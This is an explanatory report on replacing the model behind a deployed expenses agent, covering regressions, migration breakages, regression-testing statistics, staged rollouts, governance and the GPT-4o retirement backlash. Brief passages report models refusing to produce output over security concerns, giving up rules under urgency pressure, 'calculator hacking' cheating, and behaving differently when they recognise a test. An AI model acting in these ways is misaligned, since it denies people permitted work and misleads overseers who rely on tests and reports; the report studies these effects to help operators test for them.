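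The company with the expenses assistant couldn't use this method on a model it rents, because it would need the output probabilities of both models and the ability to train the new one. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each task, using known correct answers, and did not try updates that changed how the model splits text into tokens.

If operators could tell which cases were likely to flip, they could send those to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would identify them. The simplest was the new model's confidence, the probability it gave to its own answer. Other signals compared the two versions, such as how much more probability the new model gave its answer than the old model did. They scored each signal by how likely it was to rank a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen case that didn't flip. A score of 0.5 is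 no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

On MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85. But an operator handling live requests doesn't know which ones the old model would have answered correctly. Across all the questions, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63, probably because it is also low on questions that both models get wrong. Comparing the two models' full sets of answer probabilities scored higher, at 0.67 to 0.77, but it requires running both models on every question and largely amounts to checking whether the answer changed.

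Confidence was less dependable for code. When Gemma 2 replaced Gemma 1.1, confidence scored 0.42 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, which is worse than chance. Signals that compared versions helped most often on code and competition maths, but which one worked depended on the update. Combining signals rarely improved on the best single one.

Sheng and Lu simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the Gemma test, this repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. For Llama 3.1 on MBPP, it repaired 8 of 26, but accuracy stayed the same because the old model got other requests wrong that the new one would have got right. These results are probably optimistic, since Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing how they performed. The method also needs numbers from inside the models that commercial APIs mostly don't expose, and it stops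 working once the old model is retired.

### Changes that lead to a different reply

Benchmarks measure whether a model's answers are right, but a workflow can also break when a correct answer arrives late or in the wrong form, or when the model gives no answer. Providers' migration guides contain many examples.

Operators usually develop a prompt by fixing whatever the current model does wrong, so the finished prompt is full of corrections that the next model may not need. Anthropic warns that leaving old self-check instructions in a prompt makes Claude Opus 5 verify its work too much.

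A workaround written for the old model can also stop working. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed prompt lines such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests Fable 5.2 kept thinking when its effort setting was medium or higher. Thinking counts towards the maximum number of tokens a request may produce, so if that limit is low, the model can use all of it on thinking and stop before writing any text. The expenses assistant could then return a blank instead of a decision, even though nobody had edited the prompt or the limit.

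A new model may also interpret the same sentence more literally. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as reading prompts in "a literal and thorough manner", which suits precise instructions. Under the expenses rules, claims without a receipt go back to the claimant. If the old model always accepted emailed hotel invoices as receipts, staff may never have noticed that the rules don't mention emailed invoices. A more literal model could follow the rules as written and start returning those claims.

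The opposite complaint, that a model doesn't get on with the job, can result from intended behavior. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask the user a question when the answer could change the result, and this can make it stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. This may delay a chat by only a few seconds, but a job that runs on Friday night may have to wait until Monday for an answer. OpenAI also says the model can be more sensitive to instructions in skills (files that explain how to do particular tasks) and other files. If an agent has built up two years of files, the new model may follow instructions in them that earlier models largely ignored.

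To study how newer Gemini Flash models went wrong on passages that earlier versions had graded correctly, Yu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash both versions' reasoning and the human grade and asked it to classify each failure. Under UMBRELA, the most common fault was focusing on one keyword or detail instead of the whole passage, which accounted for 31.3% of the 4,933 regressions. Another 13.9% came from reading the criteria too strictly. Under EXAM, a third of the 6,854 regressions came from grading slightly relevant passages as irrelevant. In another 18.3%, the model reasoned correctly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning.

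These percentages are rough, because Gemini 3.8 Flash was classifying mistakes made by models in its own family, including itself, and the researchers checked only 50 of its classifications by hand. But the last category matters to anyone who reviews an agent by reading its explanations, since the explanation can be right while the payroll program receives the wrong grade.

A change in format can also stop another program from using a model's reply, as GPT-4's new formatting marks did in June 2023. In the UMBRELA test, 4.6% of the regressions were formatting errors.

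Replacing a model can also remove the tools developers use to enforce a format. One is prefilling, where the developer writes the start of the model's reply so that it continues in the right form. Fable 5.2 rejects prefilled replies, as Fable 5.1 did. Another is structured output, where the API makes the reply fit a specified layout. Claude Opus 5.5 supports this for organisations that manage their own encryption keys, but Fable 5.2 doesn't. Such an organisation switching from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 would have to remove the setting and check the layout in its own code.

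A new model may break a process by refusing different requests, or by reporting a refusal in a form the surrounding program doesn't recognise. In 2025, Anthropic introduced a "refusal" stop reason with its Claude 4 models, so programs had to check why a reply had ended before using it. Fable 5.2 sorts its refusals into categories, and Anthropic tells developers switching from Opus 5.5 to handle every category, including any they haven't seen before.

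Developers can have the API retry many refused requests on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. This lets the work continue, but an older model may then decide some claims while the operator thinks the assistant runs only on the new one.

Finally, a new model can use its tools differently. In a coding product at high effort settings, Anthropic saw Fable 5.2 start subagents (additional model sessions) to review its own work, which Fable 5.1 had not done on the same tasks. The review might improve the result, but subagents can account for a large part of a session's cost. Default settings can also raise the cost unnoticed. The default effort is medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2, so after a switch from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, a request that doesn't specify effort gets more thinking, and each token costs twice as much.

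### Requests that fail outright

Anthropic calls the move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 "mostly drop-in" but lists four changes that can break a developer's code, one of which is especially relevant to persistent agents. When a Claude model thinks before replying, the API returns the reasoning in a "thinking block", which the harness sends back with later messages so that the model can continue from it. Fable 5.2 checks whether the system prompt, tools or earlier messages have changed since. If they have, the request fails, and retrying it produces the same error.

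A persistent agent often edits its own memory during a session. If its harness then loads the edited memory into the system prompt, or removes an old message to save space, the next request could fail this check. Anthropic's software, such as Claude Code, manages the history to avoid the error. Developers of other harnesses can fix how the harness edits the history or, as a stopgap, have the API discard the affected reasoning so the model continues without it.

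Two of the other changes affect tools. Fable 5.2 rejects the earlier version of Anthropic's tool for operating a computer, except on Amazon Bedrock, so developers on other platforms have to adopt a new one and rewrite the code that runs it. If an agent consults a second "advisor" model, that model must now be Fable 5.2 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2. The fourth change is that Fable 5.1 can't read Fable 5.2's thinking blocks, although Fable 5.2 can read Fable 5.1's, so a company that switches back to Fable 5.1 mid-conversation loses the newer model's reasoning.

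Operators switching from older Claude models may run into another restriction, which already applied to Fable 5.1. Developers could once force a model to call a tool, for example to make an assistant look up an employee's spending limit before every decision. Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request tries to do this. Developers have to let the model choose whether to call the tool and check afterwards that it did.

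Version 2026-10-21 of Anthropic's API removed the temperature, top_p and top_k settings for every model, and a request to that version that includes any of them returns an error. Top_p and top_k also limit randomness, by excluding the less likely next tokens. Earlier API versions reject only non-default values, and only on newer models. A company could therefore keep its old model and still break the assistant by updating to the new API version.

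Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. Prompting can replace a high temperature as a way to get varied writing. It works less well for the company that set temperature to 0 so that identical claims would get identical decisions, because asking for consistency in the prompt doesn't change how the API samples tokens.

Retirement causes the simplest failure, because the provider recommends a replacement but doesn't redirect requests to it. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down a large group of models on 23 October, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having happened. If it happened on schedule, any program still requesting one of those models stopped getting answers on 23 October.

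An old model name can survive in places that nobody checks. In *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI tells developers to search for more than the literal model name before they change anything, and to leave any deliberately chosen fallback model alone. This is sensible during an upgrade, but a fallback model can be retired too. If the expenses assistant's fallback shut down in October, the company might find out only when the main model failed and the assistant had no model to run on.

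### Losing a fine-tuned model

The October shutdown also covered models that customers had fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and the older base models babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI could recommend only general models, such as GPT-5.4 mini, to replace them. A customer that had trained a model on thousands of past decisions lost that model, though it still had the examples if it had saved them.

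Earlier notices may have wrongly reassured some customers. When OpenAI stopped new training on babbage-002 and davinci-002 in 2024, it wrote that existing fine-tuned models "are not affected by this deprecation". That was true of the 2024 notice, but two years later the same fine-tuned models were on the deprecation list for October.

Normally the customer could train a replacement on a newer base model, but OpenAI is phasing out new fine-tuning. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used its fine-tuning service have not been able to start, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to create new fine-tuning jobs. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of them.

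In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer with fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini models asked whether the money spent on them would be wasted. The customer also wrote that ordinary fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 variants, and reinforcement learning (training on scores instead of example answers) only for o4-mini. If that is right, any model a customer trains in December 2026 will be usable only until mid-January.

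When a fine-tuned model shuts down depends on the platform. Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned GPT-4o running on its Foundry service until 31 March 2027, and invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and retrain there. But they had to become fine-tuning customers there by 31 March 2026, three weeks before OpenAI announced the October shutdowns. Fine-tuning an open-weight model and keeping the resulting parameters is a more durable option.

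### Whether the average gain is worth the losses

A defender of upgrades could argue that higher average quality justifies some regressions. In the worked example, 90 claims improved and 40 got worse, and a company that refused every swap that caused a regression would miss the 90 improvements. Going back to an older model can also cause regressions. When Yu and colleagues moved from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3, 21.8% of all relevance judgments went from right to wrong, compared with 6.7% when they upgraded.

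The reply is correct when mistakes are about equally serious and somebody can easily correct them. For example, if an assistant drafts emails for its owner to read, and a new model makes 90 drafts better and 40 worse, the owner edits fewer drafts overall.

Switching to a more accurate model can lose money when the new errors cost more than the old ones. If the switch removes 90 errors and adds 40, it loses money when an added error costs more than 90/40 = 2.25 times as much as a removed one. Suppose the old model's errors were mostly valid claims sent to a manager unnecessarily, each costing €5 of the manager's time. Removing 90 of them saves €450. If the 40 added errors are invalid claims that the new model approves, averaging €60 each, they cost €2,400.

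The average is also a poor guide when another program uses the result. The assistant may decide all 1,000 test claims correctly, but it sends those decisions out in a single weekly report. If the new model changes the report's layout, the payroll program can fail on all of them at once. Fixing the program may be quick once somebody notices the fault, so this is a reason to test the whole process, but not necessarily to keep the old model.

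Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users learn where a model errs and find ways to cope, so a new mistake can be worse for them than a familiar one. For this reason, they also count cases where the old and new models are both wrong but give different answers. They didn't test the argument on users.

Suppose the finance staff know the old model's weak spots, such as hotel bills in two currencies, and catch 80% of its 150 mistakes, so 30 reach payroll. The new model makes only 100 mistakes, but 40 of them are on claims that nobody has learned to check. If staff catch 80% of the other 60 and none of the 40, then 52 mistakes reach payroll, 22 more than before, even though the new model is more accurate.

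This disadvantage should shrink as staff learn the new pattern, unless the model changes again first. They would learn it faster if the company told them which kinds of claim the new model treats differently. The company can get that list from a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that it reruns after every change.

A company can't keep a retired model, but it can usually choose between several replacements. Two candidates with the same 90% accuracy can each get 40 claims wrong that the old model got right, and those 40 can be different for each candidate. The company can then choose the one that sends too many taxi receipts to a manager over the one that approves duplicate hotel bills.

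## How to test and carry out a model swap

The company can find out which claims a new model gets wrong before the payroll program acts on them. It has to start while the old model is still available, because several steps of a careful swap need both models. After the retirement date, the company can compare the new model only with the old model's logs.

### Writing down what must stay the same

The company should first record the dated snapshot, platform, reasoning setting and any fallback models the assistant runs on. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging the model's identifier with every decision. The paper is about agents that help industrial plants recover from faults, but an expenses department could use the same kind of log to see which claims a fallback model decided. The company should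 also copy the persona, rules and notes on the same day, since the assistant keeps editing its notes.

Next, the operator needs a list of the behaviours that must not change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) calls this list a production contract and gives each rule a measurable threshold. The operator groups its tests by what could go wrong and scores each group separately, so that gains in one group can't hide failures in another. A "compatibility gate" then compares the scores with the contract and holds the update for review if any group falls short. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, produce valid JSON (a format other programs can read) every time, and commit no security violations.

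A contract for the expenses assistant might look like this:

| Category | What must not change | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Approval limit | Claims above €500 go to a manager, whoever is asking | No failures |
| Receipts | Claims without a receipt go back, and the Lisbon taxi exception still applies | At most 2% wrong |
| Friday report | It goes out unprompted and the payroll program can read it | No failures |
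| Privacy | Employees see only their own claims | No failures |
| Fairness | Similar claims get the same decision in every office | No gap beyond the old model's normal variation |
| Manner | The assistant asks for confirmation no more often than now | No rise beyond the old model's normal variation |

Finance staff have to help write it, because the engineers may never have heard of the Lisbon exception. Privacy and fairness are easy to forget when the main worry is wrong decisions. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists both among its six categories of risk. The other four are factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, adversarial misuse, and instability when the model or its data changes.

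Chishti and colleagues tried their method by hand on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 programming prompts on authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each one three to five times in Claude's web interface. The database and authentication functions stayed stable across models, but the structured output often changed. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. When a prompt lacked data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned it empty because of security concerns.

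One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which Chishti and colleagues think may indicate a silent change in Anthropic's systems. With so few runs, ordinary variation could explain it equally well. They report no pass rates and couldn't see exact model versions in the web interface. The trial makes a reasonable case for scoring categories separately, but operators can't use it to estimate how often updates break things. Chishti and colleagues also admit that they set their thresholds by intuition and have no principled way to tell whether a set of tests covers enough.

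### Building the regression suite

The company should draw most of the test suite from recent claims, with each type of claim roughly as common as it is in practice, and add every past mistake that somebody had to correct. The suite also needs cases for important rules that rarely come up. Someone in finance should confirm the right outcome for each case, since the old model's decision may have been wrong.

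Code can check most of the results, including whether the assistant approved the claim, for how much, and whether the payroll program accepts the report. Vyas and colleagues similarly accept an updated model if a separate checker approves its actions, even if its text differs from the old model's. They expect changes in output format to be more common than worse reasoning. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives a clear example, comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol on following instructions. Sol scored 3.9 points lower under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking allowed small formatting differences. The strict score is the relevant one here because a payroll program accepts very little variation in format.

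Replies in ordinary prose need a human or a language model as judge, and an automatic judge can be nearly useless. The software company Verint found this when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compares several automatic measures with human judgments of 55 answers to Verint's own test questions. One off-the-shelf measure accepted about 76% of the correct answers and 69% of the incorrect ones. The best measure, which Verint wrote itself, accepted about 91% of the correct answers and 38% of the incorrect ones. Casey and colleagues then accounted for the judge's error rates when estimating how much each candidate model improved on the old one. The human judges also made mistakes, and one passed a wrong answer after misreading the source text.

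### How many cases are enough

Before testing any replacement, the company should run the old model on the whole suite at least twice to measure how much its results vary between runs. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove this variation. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding errors can change a model's reply depending on the hardware and on which other requests the server processes at the same time.

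Suppose the old model fails on 2% of claims and the company wants to know whether the new one fails on 4%. The usual formula for the number of independent runs per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For failure rates of 2% and 4%, n is about 1,140. Running 114 claims ten times each is not a substitute for 1,140 different claims, because runs of the same claim tend to succeed or fail together. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how consistent a decision is, but testing how the model handles the range of work requires more claims.

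The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates. The last column shows how many runs the company needs, with no failures, to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below the rate in the first column.

| Old failure rate | Runs per version to detect a doubling | Runs without failure to rule out this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 29 |
| 5% | 430 | 59 |
| 2% | 1,140 | 149 |
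| 1% | 2,320 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 2,995 |

A new model that handles 300 test claims perfectly could still fail on nearly 1% of real claims. If the company processes 200 claims a week, or about 10,000 a year, that would be almost 100 errors a year.

A test can therefore end without an answer, and *AgentAssay* (2026), a proposal for regression-testing agents, includes an "inconclusive" verdict for such cases. An agent that must succeed at least 85% of the time gets this verdict if it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, because its true success rate could still be below 80%. At the same 90% success rate, 100 runs are still too few for a pass, but 200 are enough.

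The company can often test fewer claims if it gives both models the same ones and compares the results claim by claim. Suppose it tests both on 500 claims. The old model gets 10 wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong, including 6 that both get wrong. If the company treats the two error rates as unrelated, the p-value is about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. But the 6 shared errors don't help show which model is better. Of the 18 claims that only one model gets wrong, the new model gets 14 wrong and the old one 4. If the models were equally reliable, each of these 18 errors would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

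This is McNemar's test, from 1947. Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided version to check whether compressing a model had made it worse, and could confirm drops in accuracy as small as 0.3 points. The more the models' errors overlap, the fewer claims the test needs. To detect a rise in errors from 2% to 4%, the company needs about 590 claims if exactly one of the two models is wrong on 3% of them. If the models' errors are unrelated, the number goes back up to about 1,140.

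Kübler and colleagues also recommend reducing the amount of testing by dropping cases on which the two versions are unlikely to differ. That works for two versions of one model, but it's riskier in a swap, because a different model may fail on claims that the old one always handled correctly.

None of this helps much with rare, serious errors. The company can't realistically collect 23,500 claims to find out whether the assistant now approves two frauds in 1,000 claims instead of one. It can instead write a few hundred test cases of fraud, such as altered receipts or the same dinner claimed by two people. The assistant should fail more often on these cases, which makes failures easier to detect, but the results won't show how often such claims arrive in practice.

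It can also take the most serious decisions away from the model. A few lines of code in the payroll program could block any payment above €500 without a manager's approval number, whichever model wrote the report. Vyas and colleagues do something similar in their plants, where a separate check must accept each action the model proposes before it is carried out.

### Running the new model on old work

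The new model should first run on a copy of the agent's persona, rules and notes, with the same harness and with tools that can't make payments. The company should rewrite the prompt or repair the notes only after this test, so that it can tell which change caused a difference. The old prompt may also work well enough. When Casey and colleagues tried five adapted prompts on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, none was clearly better than the one Verint had developed for Claude 3 Haiku. If the company does change the prompt, it should rerun the whole suite and include some cases that nobody looked at while making the changes.

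A test that replays old claims also has to restore the records and notes as they were when each claim arrived. Otherwise, if the assistant can look up past payments, it will find the payment for a claim from March, and a careful model will reject the claim as a duplicate.

OpenAI had this kind of problem on a much larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, this method had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. But it predicted "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between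 the replay and the live system. Replays of agents that use many tools have the same weakness.

The suite should also put the model under pressure and record what it does, since a model can break a rule even after stating that it will follow it. The company could submit one €620 claim in several versions: one with no pressure, one with a flight leaving in an hour, one from an impatient director, and one with an argument that the limit doesn't apply to conferences. The versions use different kinds of pressure because a model that resists a director may still give in to a deadline. In one purchasing experiment in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), where the agents had no mandate to resist, an employee's appeal to urgency brought every model's compliance close to zero.

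### Running both models on live work

Once the new model passes these tests, the company can run it on live claims and log its decisions while only the old model's decisions take effect. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls this a "shadow deployment". At 200 claims a week, three weeks would provide about 600 claims for a paired comparison. Finance staff would mainly need to review the claims on which the models disagree, plus a small sample of the others in case both models make the same mistake.

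The new model needs its own copy of the notes during this period, and the company has to check that it may send employees' claims to a second provider. A shadow run also can't show how people respond to the new model, because claimants never see the questions it would have asked.

After that, the company can let the new model handle a small share of the work, in what engineers call a canary release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt 5–10% of the traffic for 24 to 48 hours and reverting if results get worse. That may suit a busy website, but 10% of this company's claims over two working days is eight claims, which could reveal a crash but not a higher error rate. The two days also might not include a Friday. The company would do better to let the new model handle small claims from one office for several weeks, including at least one complete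 payroll run.

A canary can also limit which tools the model may use, how many times it may use them and how much it may spend, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests. The paper covers agents that propose changes to themselves, and under its rules the new version can't change during the trial. For the expenses assistant, this would mean freezing the notes, because otherwise the company would be testing a different agent by the third week from the one that passed.

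Freezing the notes also helps the company switch back to the old model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* advises restoring the whole configuration, including search indexes and anything else the model depends on. Restoring the old model with notes that the new one had rewritten would create a third agent that nobody had tested. The company should decide in advance what would make it switch back and who can order it. Switching back doesn't recover money that payroll has already paid, so someone also has to find and correct the affected claims.

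The company can't switch back to the old model once the provider retires it. It should therefore finish the move several weeks before the retirement date and have ready either a second tested model or a plan to process claims by hand.

### Suspending the agent until it passes

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a stricter rule for financial institutions. When a provider releases a new version of an agent's model, the institution must suspend the agent at once, discard the record of its normal behaviour and repeat the full validation. The agent returns to work only if it passes, and the institution can't waive this for agents in the two highest of three risk tiers.

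An agent's tier depends on its score,

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

where I is the harm it could do (1 to 10), A is its autonomy (1 to 5) and T is a weighted count of its tools, capped at 20. A score of 15.2 or more puts an agent in Tier 2, and 28.5 or more puts it in Tier 1. Suppose the expenses assistant scores 4 for autonomy, because nobody reviews its routine decisions, and 6 for its tools. If the company rates its potential harm at 6, R is 16.8 and the no-waiver rule applies. If the company rates the harm at 5, R is 14.4 and it doesn't. One point of judgment decides the matter, which is a good reason not to leave the rating to whoever wants the swap finished quickly. Narayanan and Nagaraj have the head of the business line set the harm score and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersign it.

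Validation requires at least 500 samples of the agent's reasoning in Tier 1, 200 in Tier 2 and 50 in Tier 3, and people must read at least a tenth of them. For a Tier 2 assistant, reading at least 20 samples is a modest amount of work, and the time the agent spends out of service is a larger burden. Operators of commercial models may be unable to collect the samples because they mostly can't see the raw reasoning.

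The rule is easiest to defend when a provider changes a model without warning, because nobody has tested the model that is now running. It makes less sense for an agent on a dated snapshot, because a new release doesn't change that agent. In a planned swap, the company can validate the new model while the old one keeps working, so any suspension can be short.

If a company hasn't finished testing the replacement when the old model is retired, it has to choose between running a partly tested model and having no agent. Finance staff could process expenses by hand for a while, since 200 claims a week at six minutes each take 20 hours. A hospital or emergency service might do more harm by stopping its agent than by running a partly tested one under close supervision. A strict rule against switching before testing is finished therefore needs a manual fallback and a deadline for starting the tests.

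There is no evidence yet that the rule prevents failures. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested other parts of their framework in a simulation of 17 agents, using artificial data and no language model, but they didn't simulate a model change.

### Who approves the swap and who hears about it

At the expenses company, the head of finance should approve the swap, since finance will bear the cost of wrong decisions. The engineers can recommend a model and present the results, but if a cheaper model helps their budget, they shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether it is good enough. *AURA* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in large recommendation services, where a named person is responsible for every change that ships. The team also checks its prompts against past results before upgrading a model.

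Someone at the company also has to receive the provider's retirement notices. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, points out that these emails go to the account that created the API key, which may belong to a contractor. Some developers learned of a retirement only when their software returned a 404 error. The company should have notices sent to a shared address that several people read, and put the retirement date in the finance department's calendar.

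A manager in finance is probably the best person to tell employees about the swap, and should do so before the new model handles any real claims. Employees need to know the date, which kinds of claim the new model treats differently, and how to ask a person to check a decision. Those who review the assistant's work need more detail.

An auditor needs records of both the swap and the decisions that followed it. The swap records include the two exact configurations, the contract, the test results, the trial dates, any return to the old model and the name of the person who approved the change. For each decision, Narayanan and Nagaraj would log the agent's identity, the time, a fingerprint of the input, the reasoning, the tools used and their results, the action and the output. The log must be tamper-evident, and the risk department must be able to read it without going through the business line.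 Narayanan and Nagaraj give seven years as a typical retention period. The company should add the model's identifier to each entry, and it must keep the claim itself because an auditor can't reconstruct a claim from its fingerprint.

### What organisations do in practice

There is little evidence from 2026 on how companies carry out swaps. The broadest study, by Kim, covers public code on GitHub, not companies' internal systems. He searched for code changes that moved an application away from a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, and found 3,933 matches. After correcting for false matches, he estimates that 82% of the real moves came after the model's shutdown date. Developers who wait that long can no longer rerun the old model, compare it with the new one on live work or switch back.

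Kim's data only partly support his claim that these applications had already started to fail. Two people who read a sample of the late changes classed only 40% as repairs to a broken product. Another 45% were planned changes that mentioned no fault, and some of the applications may not have been in use.

Only 4.5% of the descriptions of these changes, including those for models not yet shut down, mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, though 11% of the changes added a check to the code. Developers may have run tests without mentioning them, so these figures don't show how many tested. Still, it seems likely that most only changed the model's name. Some failures were hard to notice. For example, after its model disappeared, one application identified every dog as a golden retriever.

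Experience didn't seem to help much. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, the share of moves that came late was 73% both the first time and afterwards. The sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

Verint handled its swap more carefully. Eleven models met its requirements on cost, privacy and regional availability. Casey and colleagues rejected two that couldn't reliably produce the required format, and others that were too slow or not measurably better than Claude 3 Haiku. They chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Nova 2 Lite for processing files. But they based the decision on average correctness and did not report negative flips. They also acknowledge that their small test sets may have led them to reject suitable models.

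### What testing can miss

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising one much less often with real conversations than with traditional safety tests, which is another reason to build a suite from actual claims. But real cases only reflect the work that people gave to the old model. If the new one is quicker or friendlier, staff may start asking it about tax or sick leave, which the suite won't cover.

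Some effects appear only after weeks of use. The finance staff may check fewer claims because the new model explains its decisions so well, or employees may learn that it accepts a certain excuse. A shadow run can't reveal either effect, because nobody is dealing with the new model yet. The company should keep sampling the new model's decisions after the swap and give staff a simple way to report that something seems wrong.

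## Why users protested when GPT-4o was replaced

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and other older models without warning. Some users complained that the change had disrupted how they worked, and others said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

### From GPT-5's launch to GPT-4o's retirement

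GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original, as Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Complaints quickly filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. In a question session on Reddit, users told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5 felt "dumber". Altman replied that the router, which picks a model for each request, had not been working as intended, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025). A software fault may therefore have caused some of the early complaints.

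Altman also wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, but the mistake he conceded in the same post was "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows".

By 10 August Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. Only paying subscribers could select it again. He said OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

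On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. A month later, questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestream with Altman. He said that the model harmed some users, but promised that paying adults would keep access, at least for now. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article that To Vima republished as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*.

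OpenAI announced the retirement on 29 January 2026, fifteen days before it took effect. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It considered both problems addressed because, it said, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and more settings for tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o in August, left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o.

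More than half a dozen petitions against the decision gathered signatures from more than 20,000 people. One demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o".

Some users hoped to keep using GPT-4o through the API, where OpenAI had announced no changes. But on 17 February OpenAI removed `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the alias for the version used in ChatGPT. The newest dated snapshot was from November 2024, and Wu found in August 2026 that OpenAI had still not released one of the later version. Users could therefore pay for an older GPT-4o, but not the version they had been talking to.

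### Three kinds of loss

Protesters had lost different things, and a remedy for one loss may not help with another. Some had lost a tool that suited their work. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a user who called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business" and described its removal without notice as a huge blow. Such users had learned the model's quirks and built prompts around them. Like a company whose prompts stop working after an upgrade, they would have benefited from time to test a replacement.

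Other users missed the way GPT-4o talked. One told OpenAI that it didn't matter whether the new model was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". OpenAI's settings for warmth and enthusiasm are a reasonable response to this complaint if they can reproduce what these users liked.

A third group felt they had lost a relationship. One user wrote of the companion they had named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This user identified Rui with the underlying model, which Kang and colleagues call M. On that view, transferring the name, instructions and saved conversations to GPT-5 could not bring him back.

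Other people see a companion as separate from the infrastructure running it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found this view in five Reddit communities for users of AI companions. After the companion app Soulmate shut down, many of the 58 users in an earlier study tried to recreate their companions on other services. Exporting the chats and persona may be enough for someone who thinks this way, but it would have been little comfort to Rui's owner.

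The three losses often overlap. Of the posts Wu classified as valuing GPT-4o's personal help or a shared history of working with it, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship. A complaint about work can therefore leave out much of what the person misses, especially if they expect ridicule for admitting it.

### The study of 1,482 posts

Lai examined how these complaints turned into a campaign under the hashtag #keep4o. She used the official search interface of the social network X to collect English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. After removing duplicates, she had 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Of these posts, 28% came from the ten most active accounts, including 79 from one account.

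Two researchers read every post and developed ten codes, such as "companionship attribution" and "productivity boost". A post could receive several codes, and 59% received none. About 27% of all posts expressed relational attachment, 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6% expressed both.

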